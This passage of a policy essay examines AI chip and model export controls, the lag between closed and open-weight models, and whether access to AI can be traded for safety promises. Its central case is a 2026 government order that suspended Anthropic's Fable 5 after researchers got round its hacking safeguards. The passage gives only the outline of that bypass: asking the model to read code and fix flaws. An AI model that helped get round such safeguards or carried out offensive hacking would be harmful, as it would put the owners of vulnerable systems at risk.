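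Amodei also thought the controls were never meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. Smugglers can hide a billion dollars of trade but would struggle to hide a hundred billion. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027, and wanted to keep China from getting them.

The two sides disagree mostly about the purpose of the controls. R1 is strong evidence that the controls had failed by January 2025 if they were supposed to stop a Chinese company from matching a particular American model. But if they were supposed to limit how large Chinese models could get and how many people could use them, one model trained on 2,048 chips is little evidence of success or failure.

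The later evidence is mixed. Amodei wrote that several companies could make good reasoning models only because everyone was still spending so little on reinforcement learning, and predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true". That has not happened so far. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the company's October 2026 model as its earlier Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, covering hundreds of kinds of task. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3.

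But Moonshot may not have done this with legal chips. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the White House had accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, the problem was enforcement, which supports Lin and Heim's advice to give BIS more staff. If it is false, a Chinese company trained a model of that size within the rules nearly three years after the H800 ban, which weakens the case for patience.

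### Anthropic limits Mythos Preview, April 2026

The diffusion rule was a government attempt to ration things that American companies wanted to sell, whereas the rationing of Mythos Preview began with its developer.

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and gave it to eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, and about forty more that run or protect critical infrastructure. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* describes the programme, Project Glasswing, which was meant to let defenders fix their software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, one of them 27 years old.

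Some security experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Stanislav Fort, who founded a security company, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system whose discovery Anthropic had presented as an achievement. That is a fair criticism of the example, but Mythos had also written a working attack for the flaw without human help, which is harder than detecting it.

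On the day of the announcement, a small group in a private online forum got access without permission. At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 organisations to 120. Officials worried about misuse, and that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve more customers without slowing the service to federal agencies.

OpenAI took a different approach that month with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a weaker model for finding software flaws, which it offered to thousands of vetted defenders.

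### The order of 12 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review that let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that screen for requests related to hacking and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

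Then researchers at Amazon found a way round the safeguards, and the government heard about it. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody.

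In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic thought that if the government recalled models for this, no company could release a model.

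Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in its tests, several less capable models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The report had also included one case in which Fable 5 wrote code to exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic listed for this test could do that too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic obviously wanted the bypass to look minor, but anyone with a copy of Kimi K2.7 can repeat that part of the test. If the result is right, the order did not stop any foreign attacker from getting the behaviour described in the report.

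A better defence of the order is that nobody could know on 12 June how far the bypass went. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people. Stopping such a model for a few weeks is a modest sacrifice if there is a real chance that its safeguards have failed. The stop was possible only because Anthropic held the weights, and no government could have done the same with Kimi K3.

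Anthropic did not fight the order in court. It trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster reports of bypasses, and staff and computing for joint research, although some of this work was already under way.

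### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The January 2025 rule applied to copies of model weights. In June 2026 the weights stayed under Anthropic's control, and only a service crossed the border. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) describes this as the difference between having a technology and having access to what it can do, and doubts that export law clearly covers access.

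Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the legal problem with the Commerce Department's use of an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular product. The department had sent such letters to Nvidia about chips for China. But its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and companies had relied on them since. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none.

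The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence services in specific countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that there was evidence of a risk from those services but found no precedent for using the regulation against every foreigner.

### What the order meant for allies

The diffusion rule had favoured America's allies. A British company could have bought unlimited chips and received the weights of the largest closed models. Under the June order, a British engineer working for Anthropic in the United States could not use the company's own model. The order also applied to most of the staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, who are foreign nationals under American law, although the institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with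 the government on access for its partners abroad.

Businesses and analysts raised the clearest objections. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government, arguing among other things that the order exceeded its legal powers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advised companies to prepare for losing American models at short notice.

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argued that the order had shown other governments that the US could withhold AI at will, and that some would probably turn to Chinese models. It also questioned the motive for the order, because the Pentagon had been in a public dispute with Anthropic since the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

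This is only a prediction about allied governments. An interruption of less than three weeks is unlikely on its own to make a government replace its AI suppliers, but it makes the risk of losing access much easier to imagine. OpenAI gave Chinese developers two weeks' notice in 2024, whereas Canadian and British customers of Fable 5 lost access in one evening to a service they were paying for and Anthropic wanted to sell them.

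An open-weight model removes that risk, but it does not make a country independent, because most of the good chips for running it are American.

### How long Fable 5 stayed ahead

When Fable 5 came out, it was stronger than any model with public weights. The most convenient way to measure how long that lead lasted is Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge.

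In September 2026, on version 4.3 of the index, Fable 5 scored 50 and the two best open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored 44, according to the firm's figures, archived by The Code. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 when Moonshot began selling access to it on 23 October, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). That beat Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, which scored 53. Moonshot published the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release the next day.

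Open-weight models had therefore passed Fable 5's general score by 4 November at the latest, 148 days after Fable 5 was released on 9 June. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview. The June interruption lasted 19 of the 148 days, counting to the day customers got the model back.

However, the figure depends on the version of the index. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, in which 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers, and the ranking changed.

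| Model | Weights | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Public from November | 55 | 46 |

The gap between the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points on the old version of the test to 12 on the new one, with no change in the models. Other researchers had found the same pattern on private tests. Fable 5 was three points behind GPT-6 Astra on the old version. If it were in roughly the same place on the new one, it would score in the low fifties, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would not have caught it. So the 148-day lead is right by one reasonable measure, and a stricter one would probably make it longer.

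Fable 5's score of 50 is also a little uncertain. Artificial Analysis tested it with its safeguards on, and an older model answered any question the safeguards blocked, so the underlying model may score higher.

### Cyber ability is a separate question

The general score is weak evidence of hacking ability, which was the reason for restricting Mythos and for the June order. Moonshot itself says that Kimi K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models at hacking.

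Part of this was deliberate. Constantin reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before publishing it, because it did not want to extend what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the published version and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

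The company produced these numbers on its own test, and they do not show how the model compares with Mythos 5. They show that the cuts achieved little, since the published model lost about a tenth of its ability and was still far better at attacking software than the one Moonshot had published in July. Anyone who downloads it can also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

By making the cuts, Moonshot withheld a capability, as OpenAI had with o1 and Anthropic had with Mythos. It had a model that was better at hacking and chose to publish a weaker one. But by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, whose weights were already public, solved 85.7% of the same tasks.

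## What a short lead is worth in a bargain

Several groups of researchers have suggested that governments could trade access to advanced AI for promises about safety. Most wrote before R1 came out or soon afterwards. R1 matters to their idea because a country has little reason to promise anything for a model if it expects to download a similar one for free a few months later.

### What the proposals would offer

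Clare and colleagues describe three things a leading state could share: resources for building AI (such as chips and training data), access to finished models, and money (such as part of AI companies' profits). After a release like R1, money buys as much as before, and chips become more useful because there are better free models to run on them. Access to a model is the only one of the three that a free download can replace.

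Clare and colleagues recognised this problem when they warned that benefit sharing might be redundant, and noted in early 2025 that most of the world could already use downloadable models close to the best. But they were asking whether people in poorer countries need help to get AI at all. When they discuss bargaining over safety rules, they compare conditional access with Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civil nuclear technology. They don't mention there that countries can download free AI models, which they couldn't do with reactors.

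*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or buy advanced models and distribute them. More speculatively, it suggests that countries could earn membership and access by joining a governance regime, for instance by agreeing to stricter regulation or to limits on military AI. In explaining why regulators struggle to decide which models to cover, the paper notes that the frontier models of a year ago are "now both outdated and widely available". The same applies to models offered as a reward, so a Collaborative would have to keep supplying new ones to have anything to offer.

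Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Signatories would require audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and would pause its development if government safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. They mention sharing AI resources and technology with states that are not at the forefront as one way to attract signatories, but don't discuss there whether freely available models would make that offer less attractive.

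They also describe an incentive that free models hardly affect. Under a scheme they take from earlier work, states would have to restrict trade in AI products with countries that an international body had not certified. Even if a country outside the scheme downloaded every open-weight model, its companies would still lose customers abroad.

One 2024 suggestion was that the US government could offer other states models one to three generations behind its best, which would reward them without giving away the lead. This assumes such models would still be better than anything the recipients could otherwise get. That could be true if the best American models became government secrets. In 2026, with open-weight models only months behind, a model two generations old would often already have had a free equivalent.

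*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published almost a year after R1, combines technology transfer with efforts to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. The two goals depend on each other, because a government cannot use access to dangerous abilities as a reward if they spread anyway.

### A calculation with made-up values

Suppose that having a better model than any free one is worth v a month to a buyer. The value of v could be $1 million or $1 billion, and the comparison would be the same. A supplier offers one particular model, which it has just released. Open-weight developers match it after a lag of L months, and the supplier needs D months to deliver. The buyer then enjoys the advantage for L − D months, or not at all if delivery takes longer than the lag:

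value = v × max(0, L − D)

R1's lag of 130 days is about 4.3 months. If delivery comes a year after the offer, the lead minus the delay (L − D) is negative, so the promised model is worth nothing beyond what the buyer can download by then. Governments can take longer than a year to act, as with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force 20 months after its first signatures.

Continuing access to the supplier's newest model works differently, because every release starts a new lead. If the supplier releases a model every six months, the buyer is ahead of the free models for the first L months after each release, and always ahead if L is six or more. A wait before access begins doesn't reduce this lead, because the buyer gets whichever model is newest at the time.

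The table gives both kinds of offer for lags of two to ten months, which is roughly the range that researchers have measured.

| Offer | Lag of 2 months | 4.3 months | 6 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named model, delivered at once | 2v | 4.3v | 6v | 10v |
| Named model, delivered after 3 months | 0 | 1.3v | 3v | 7v |
| Named model, delivered after 6 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4v |
| Named model, delivered after 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
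| Newest model for a year, starting after 12 months | 4v | 8.6v | 12v | 12v |

If delivery takes a year, free models will have caught up with the model named in the deal before it arrives, even if they lag by ten months. The length of the lag matters a good deal if the supplier can deliver within a few months. It also matters for continuing access, since with a two-month lag, a buyer who pays for the newest model is ahead of the free ones only a third of the time.

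The difference between the two offers is greatest when the supplier wants a lasting promise in return. Suppose the buyer loses half of v for each month it keeps the promise. With a lag of 4.3 months, a named model delivered at once is worth 4.3v, which offsets less than nine months of restraint. After that, the buyer gains nothing by keeping the promise. A year of continuing access is worth 8.6v and the buyer loses 6v through a year of restraint, so the bargain still makes sense in its fifth year. With a lag of two months, the bargain never makes sense, because a year of continuing access is worth only 4v.

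The calculation is crude because it treats every lead as equally valuable. A supplier that often releases small improvements would nearly always be ahead, but by very little. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days and gained three points on the Intelligence Index. A buyer might reasonably place little value on a three-point lead.

Discounts on a model lose their value in a similar way. Clare and colleagues calculated that moderate use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. A subsidy would have made a real difference to users there at the time. If the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, then a year later the same use would cost about $1.40 a month.

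The formula also assumes that the buyer waits for somebody else to publish. A buyer that can train its own models may close the gap itself, and its promise about safety matters most. DeepSeek, for example, matched o1 itself in 130 days. A government asked to give up its own leading AI companies would probably want more than access in return, such as a say in how the other side uses its models.

### Was R1 really a substitute for o1?

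R1 is good evidence that an offer of o1 would have lost much of its appeal within 130 days. How much it would have lost depends on what the buyer wanted. R1 matched o1's reasoning but not, for example, its knowledge of facts. OpenAI also sold o1 as a finished service, whereas somebody has to install, secure and maintain a downloaded model. For a buyer who wanted that knowledge and service, the lead lasted longer than 130 days.

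But many buyers don't need the best model. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. American models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also available in Singapore. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and Cheung and Wang write that people in Africa and Latin America adopted the Chinese models quickly. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but the pattern is a problem for anyone planning an access offer. For a government that wants a chatbot to answer questions about pensions, v may be close to zero even if the supplier is far ahead.

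A more serious objection is that free weights are of little use to a government without GPUs, since the full R1 needs about 16 AI chips to run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 had data centres offering GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 cloud regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. The United States also has about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's GPU clusters.

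Gomes answers that countries without GPUs can download smaller models that run on ordinary servers, and adapt them to local needs. But the distilled version of R1 that runs on a laptop is far weaker than the full model, so such a country gets something like an older model for free. It could instead rent the full R1 from a foreign cloud company. That costs money and makes the country dependent on a foreign supplier again, though it can choose among many hosts.

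The shortage of chips therefore weakens the case that R1 made access worthless, but it mostly strengthens offers of chips and computing. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, and that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Chips can't be downloaded, so a supplier of them doesn't lose its lead when a rival publishes a model. The Biden administration's offer of 50,000 extra chips to countries that aligned their policies with Washington's would have kept its value after R1. But chips also help the recipient build its own models, including dangerous ones, as Clare and colleagues point out.

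The leader also renews its lead. OpenAI released o3 less than three months after R1 came out. Someone with continuing access to OpenAI's models would have been ahead in mathematics in the autumn of 2024, roughly level in early 2025 and ahead again by the spring. R1 took away the value of o1 without giving DeepSeek the lead, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table.

Critics could also argue that R1 came at an unusually good moment for open-weight models and that their gap with closed models has since grown. The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from private tests, on which open-weight models are about eight to ten months behind. If those tests are right, a named model delivered within a few months would be worth having, but not one delivered after a year.

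Liang's own estimate would change that. He told the investors that the shortage of computing put China two years behind, and with a 24-month lag, a model delivered after a year would still be worth 12v. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has also said that the gap between Chinese and American models may not have narrowed. But Liang based his estimate on computing power, and nobody who has compared the models has found a gap anywhere near that long. He was also talking to people whose money would help pay for more computing.

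### Where a few months are worth a lot

The formula gives a model no value once a free equivalent appears, which is roughly right for a model that answers questions but wrong for one that finds flaws in software. A bank that spends four months fixing its systems with a powerful model keeps the repairs after attackers get an equally good one. The lead may be worth most to those who know it will end soon.

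Anthropic used this reasoning for Project Glasswing, its limited release of Mythos Preview, and offered participants $100 million in usage credits. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* acknowledged that restricting release "only buys time", because Chinese companies had repeatedly matched American models within months, but argued that the time was valuable to defenders. Ho and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a Collaborative could give experts a head start in studying threats that other AI systems would soon pose.

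An offer of early access for defence could therefore provide real bargaining power. *Too Dangerous to Deploy* describes European governments left out of the programme and unsure how to get reliable access. They could try to build their own models, rely on a mix of American and Chinese ones, or make deals with the United States. The article also predicted that China would have more reason to negotiate, because its companies would stay exposed until they had something comparable.

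The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two sources who said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests. But the public response was mostly to call for a substitute. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360, said China needed to develop its own Mythos. By October the two governments had set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which does not mention access to American models as part of the arrangement.

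Speed matters even more for a model that finds security flaws than for an ordinary one. A country that gets defensive access after attackers have caught up may already have been attacked. The supplier also has to trust the recipient, since a spy agency could use the same model to find flaws. Checking a recipient takes time, though, and the lead lasts only a few months. Allies are the most likely customers, and the offer would be hardest to make to a rival government.

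### Whether Chinese companies will keep publishing

The lag in the calculation ends when somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model. If a rival matched the leader but kept its model closed, customers would have a second seller, but that seller and its government could still refuse them.

By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, so Beijing's policy on them matters a great deal. Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing supports open weights for practical reasons. Developers around the world improve the models for free, which partly makes up for China's lack of chips. Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to models whose weights are public. Government offices, banks and the army can run a downloaded model offline on secret data, with no supplier who could switch it off. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing also poses little security risk to China,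 because few people have the chips to misuse the largest models at scale, and the United States, which has the chips, already has better models.

Companies also have commercial reasons to release open weights. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, said the company switched to open weights after seeing how famous R1 had made DeepSeek, and that as a Chinese company it could not otherwise enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells Qwen 3 Max only through its API, after what Chinese media described as a dispute between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted the revenue. A company that is already famous abroad, or that has outside investors to repay, has less reason to give its best model away.

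Beijing began to show signs of caution in 2026:

- In May, legal experts at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property division proposed three tiers. Developers would register basic open-source tools, submit advanced ones to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones from general release.
- In June and July, commerce ministry officials met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Two of Reuters' sources said the limits could cover open models as well as closed ones, but might apply only to future releases.
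- In late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV explained the tiered approach to the general public.
- On 16 October, the ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies.

The October draft is milder than the summer's discussions suggested. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases, so it would not affect R1. Companies would need licences to export the restricted technologies, but the ministry promised a simpler procedure for open-source exports. The outright bans cover technology that no company was likely to publish anyway. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that they apply to the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve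 defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

But the draft would give the government a chance to stop a release before it happens. Exporters already had to register certain transfers from 16 October. On 22 October an account affiliated with CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within three weeks of the draft. These early signs suggest that Beijing wants to know about releases but isn't yet trying to prevent them. The consultation was due to close on 15 November, and a final list could be stricter.

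If Beijing does hold a capability back, it will most likely be hacking. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Huang Li, a Chinese scholar, has called for a ban on publishing any model whose parameters someone could use to find weaknesses in computer systems. Capabilities in mathematics, writing and ordinary programming would presumably stay freely available. The leader's advantage would then last longer in hacking, where early access is already worth most, while offers of access to everyday models would remain weak bargaining tools.

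Chinese restrictions would lengthen the lag, but perhaps not by much even if they covered everything. Without the Chinese models, the lag in December 2026 might have been closer to six months than three, judging by Amazon's Ergo, the newest American open-weight model on Raschka's index. A named model would still be worthless in a bargain after a year.

The true effect could be larger, because Chinese competition is part of the reason American companies release open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. If the Chinese models disappeared, OpenAI would have less reason to release another. American developers would also lose the methods that companies like DeepSeek describe in their papers.

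The two governments could also deliberately lengthen the lag. Loke and Casper, writing in The Wire China in June 2026, argued that open-weight models are an unusually good subject for cooperation because researchers anywhere can inspect them without trusting the developer. They proposed a joint working group that might eventually agree on shared standards, including possible red lines for dangerous abilities. If both governments kept to such limits, the leader's most dangerous capabilities would stay scarce for longer, and the leading state could offer controlled access to them. But those offers would depend on an existing agreement with its main rival, so it could hardly use them to win that agreement.

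### The cost of being able to cut a customer off

Continuing access is the offer that keeps its value, but only while the buyer trusts the supplier. The supplier can enforce a promise by threatening to cut the buyer off, but the risk of losing access also makes the service worth less.

Suppose a supplier is always ahead and offers five years of access, but the buyer thinks there is some chance each month, p, that the supplier will cut it off for good. The expected number of months of access out of n is

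(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p

With p at 1% and n at 60, the buyer can expect about 45 months of access, compared with about 18 when p is 5%. At 5%, the fear of losing access would remove more than two-thirds of the offer's value, more than the lag removes in any version of the table's last row.

Nobody knows the right figure for p, but the June 2026 order gave buyers a reason to raise it, because Fable 5's customers had done nothing to cause the interruption. Even a buyer who keeps its side of a bargain therefore has to worry about the supplier's government as well as the supplier.

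Clare and colleagues describe two ways a leading state could abuse its position. It could let other countries come to rely on its models, then threaten to withdraw them unless those countries adopt certain policies. Or it could put new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to lift them in return for concessions. They also expect poorer countries to doubt promises of this kind, because few rich countries have ever met the United Nations target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid.

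Free models reduce this danger. A country that loses its access can fall back on the best open-weight model, so it loses v a month and has the trouble of switching. This makes it safer to accept an access offer and easier to walk away from one. More customers may be willing to sign, but the supplier will not be able to ask much of them.

China has tried the opposite approach. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, with access to models in place of loans. But members could download most of what China had to offer before they joined, and China cannot take it back, so it can't enforce a promise by threatening to cut them off. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, thinks China will gain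 influence anyway, because countries that build on Chinese models will come to accept Chinese technical standards. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". That may happen over time, but it is not a bargain over safety, since the countries haven't agreed to any particular restraint.

An American supplier could remove the fear of a cut-off in the same way, by handing over the weights of its newest model. It would then have no way to enforce the buyer's promise and would have to hope the buyer never leaked a copy.
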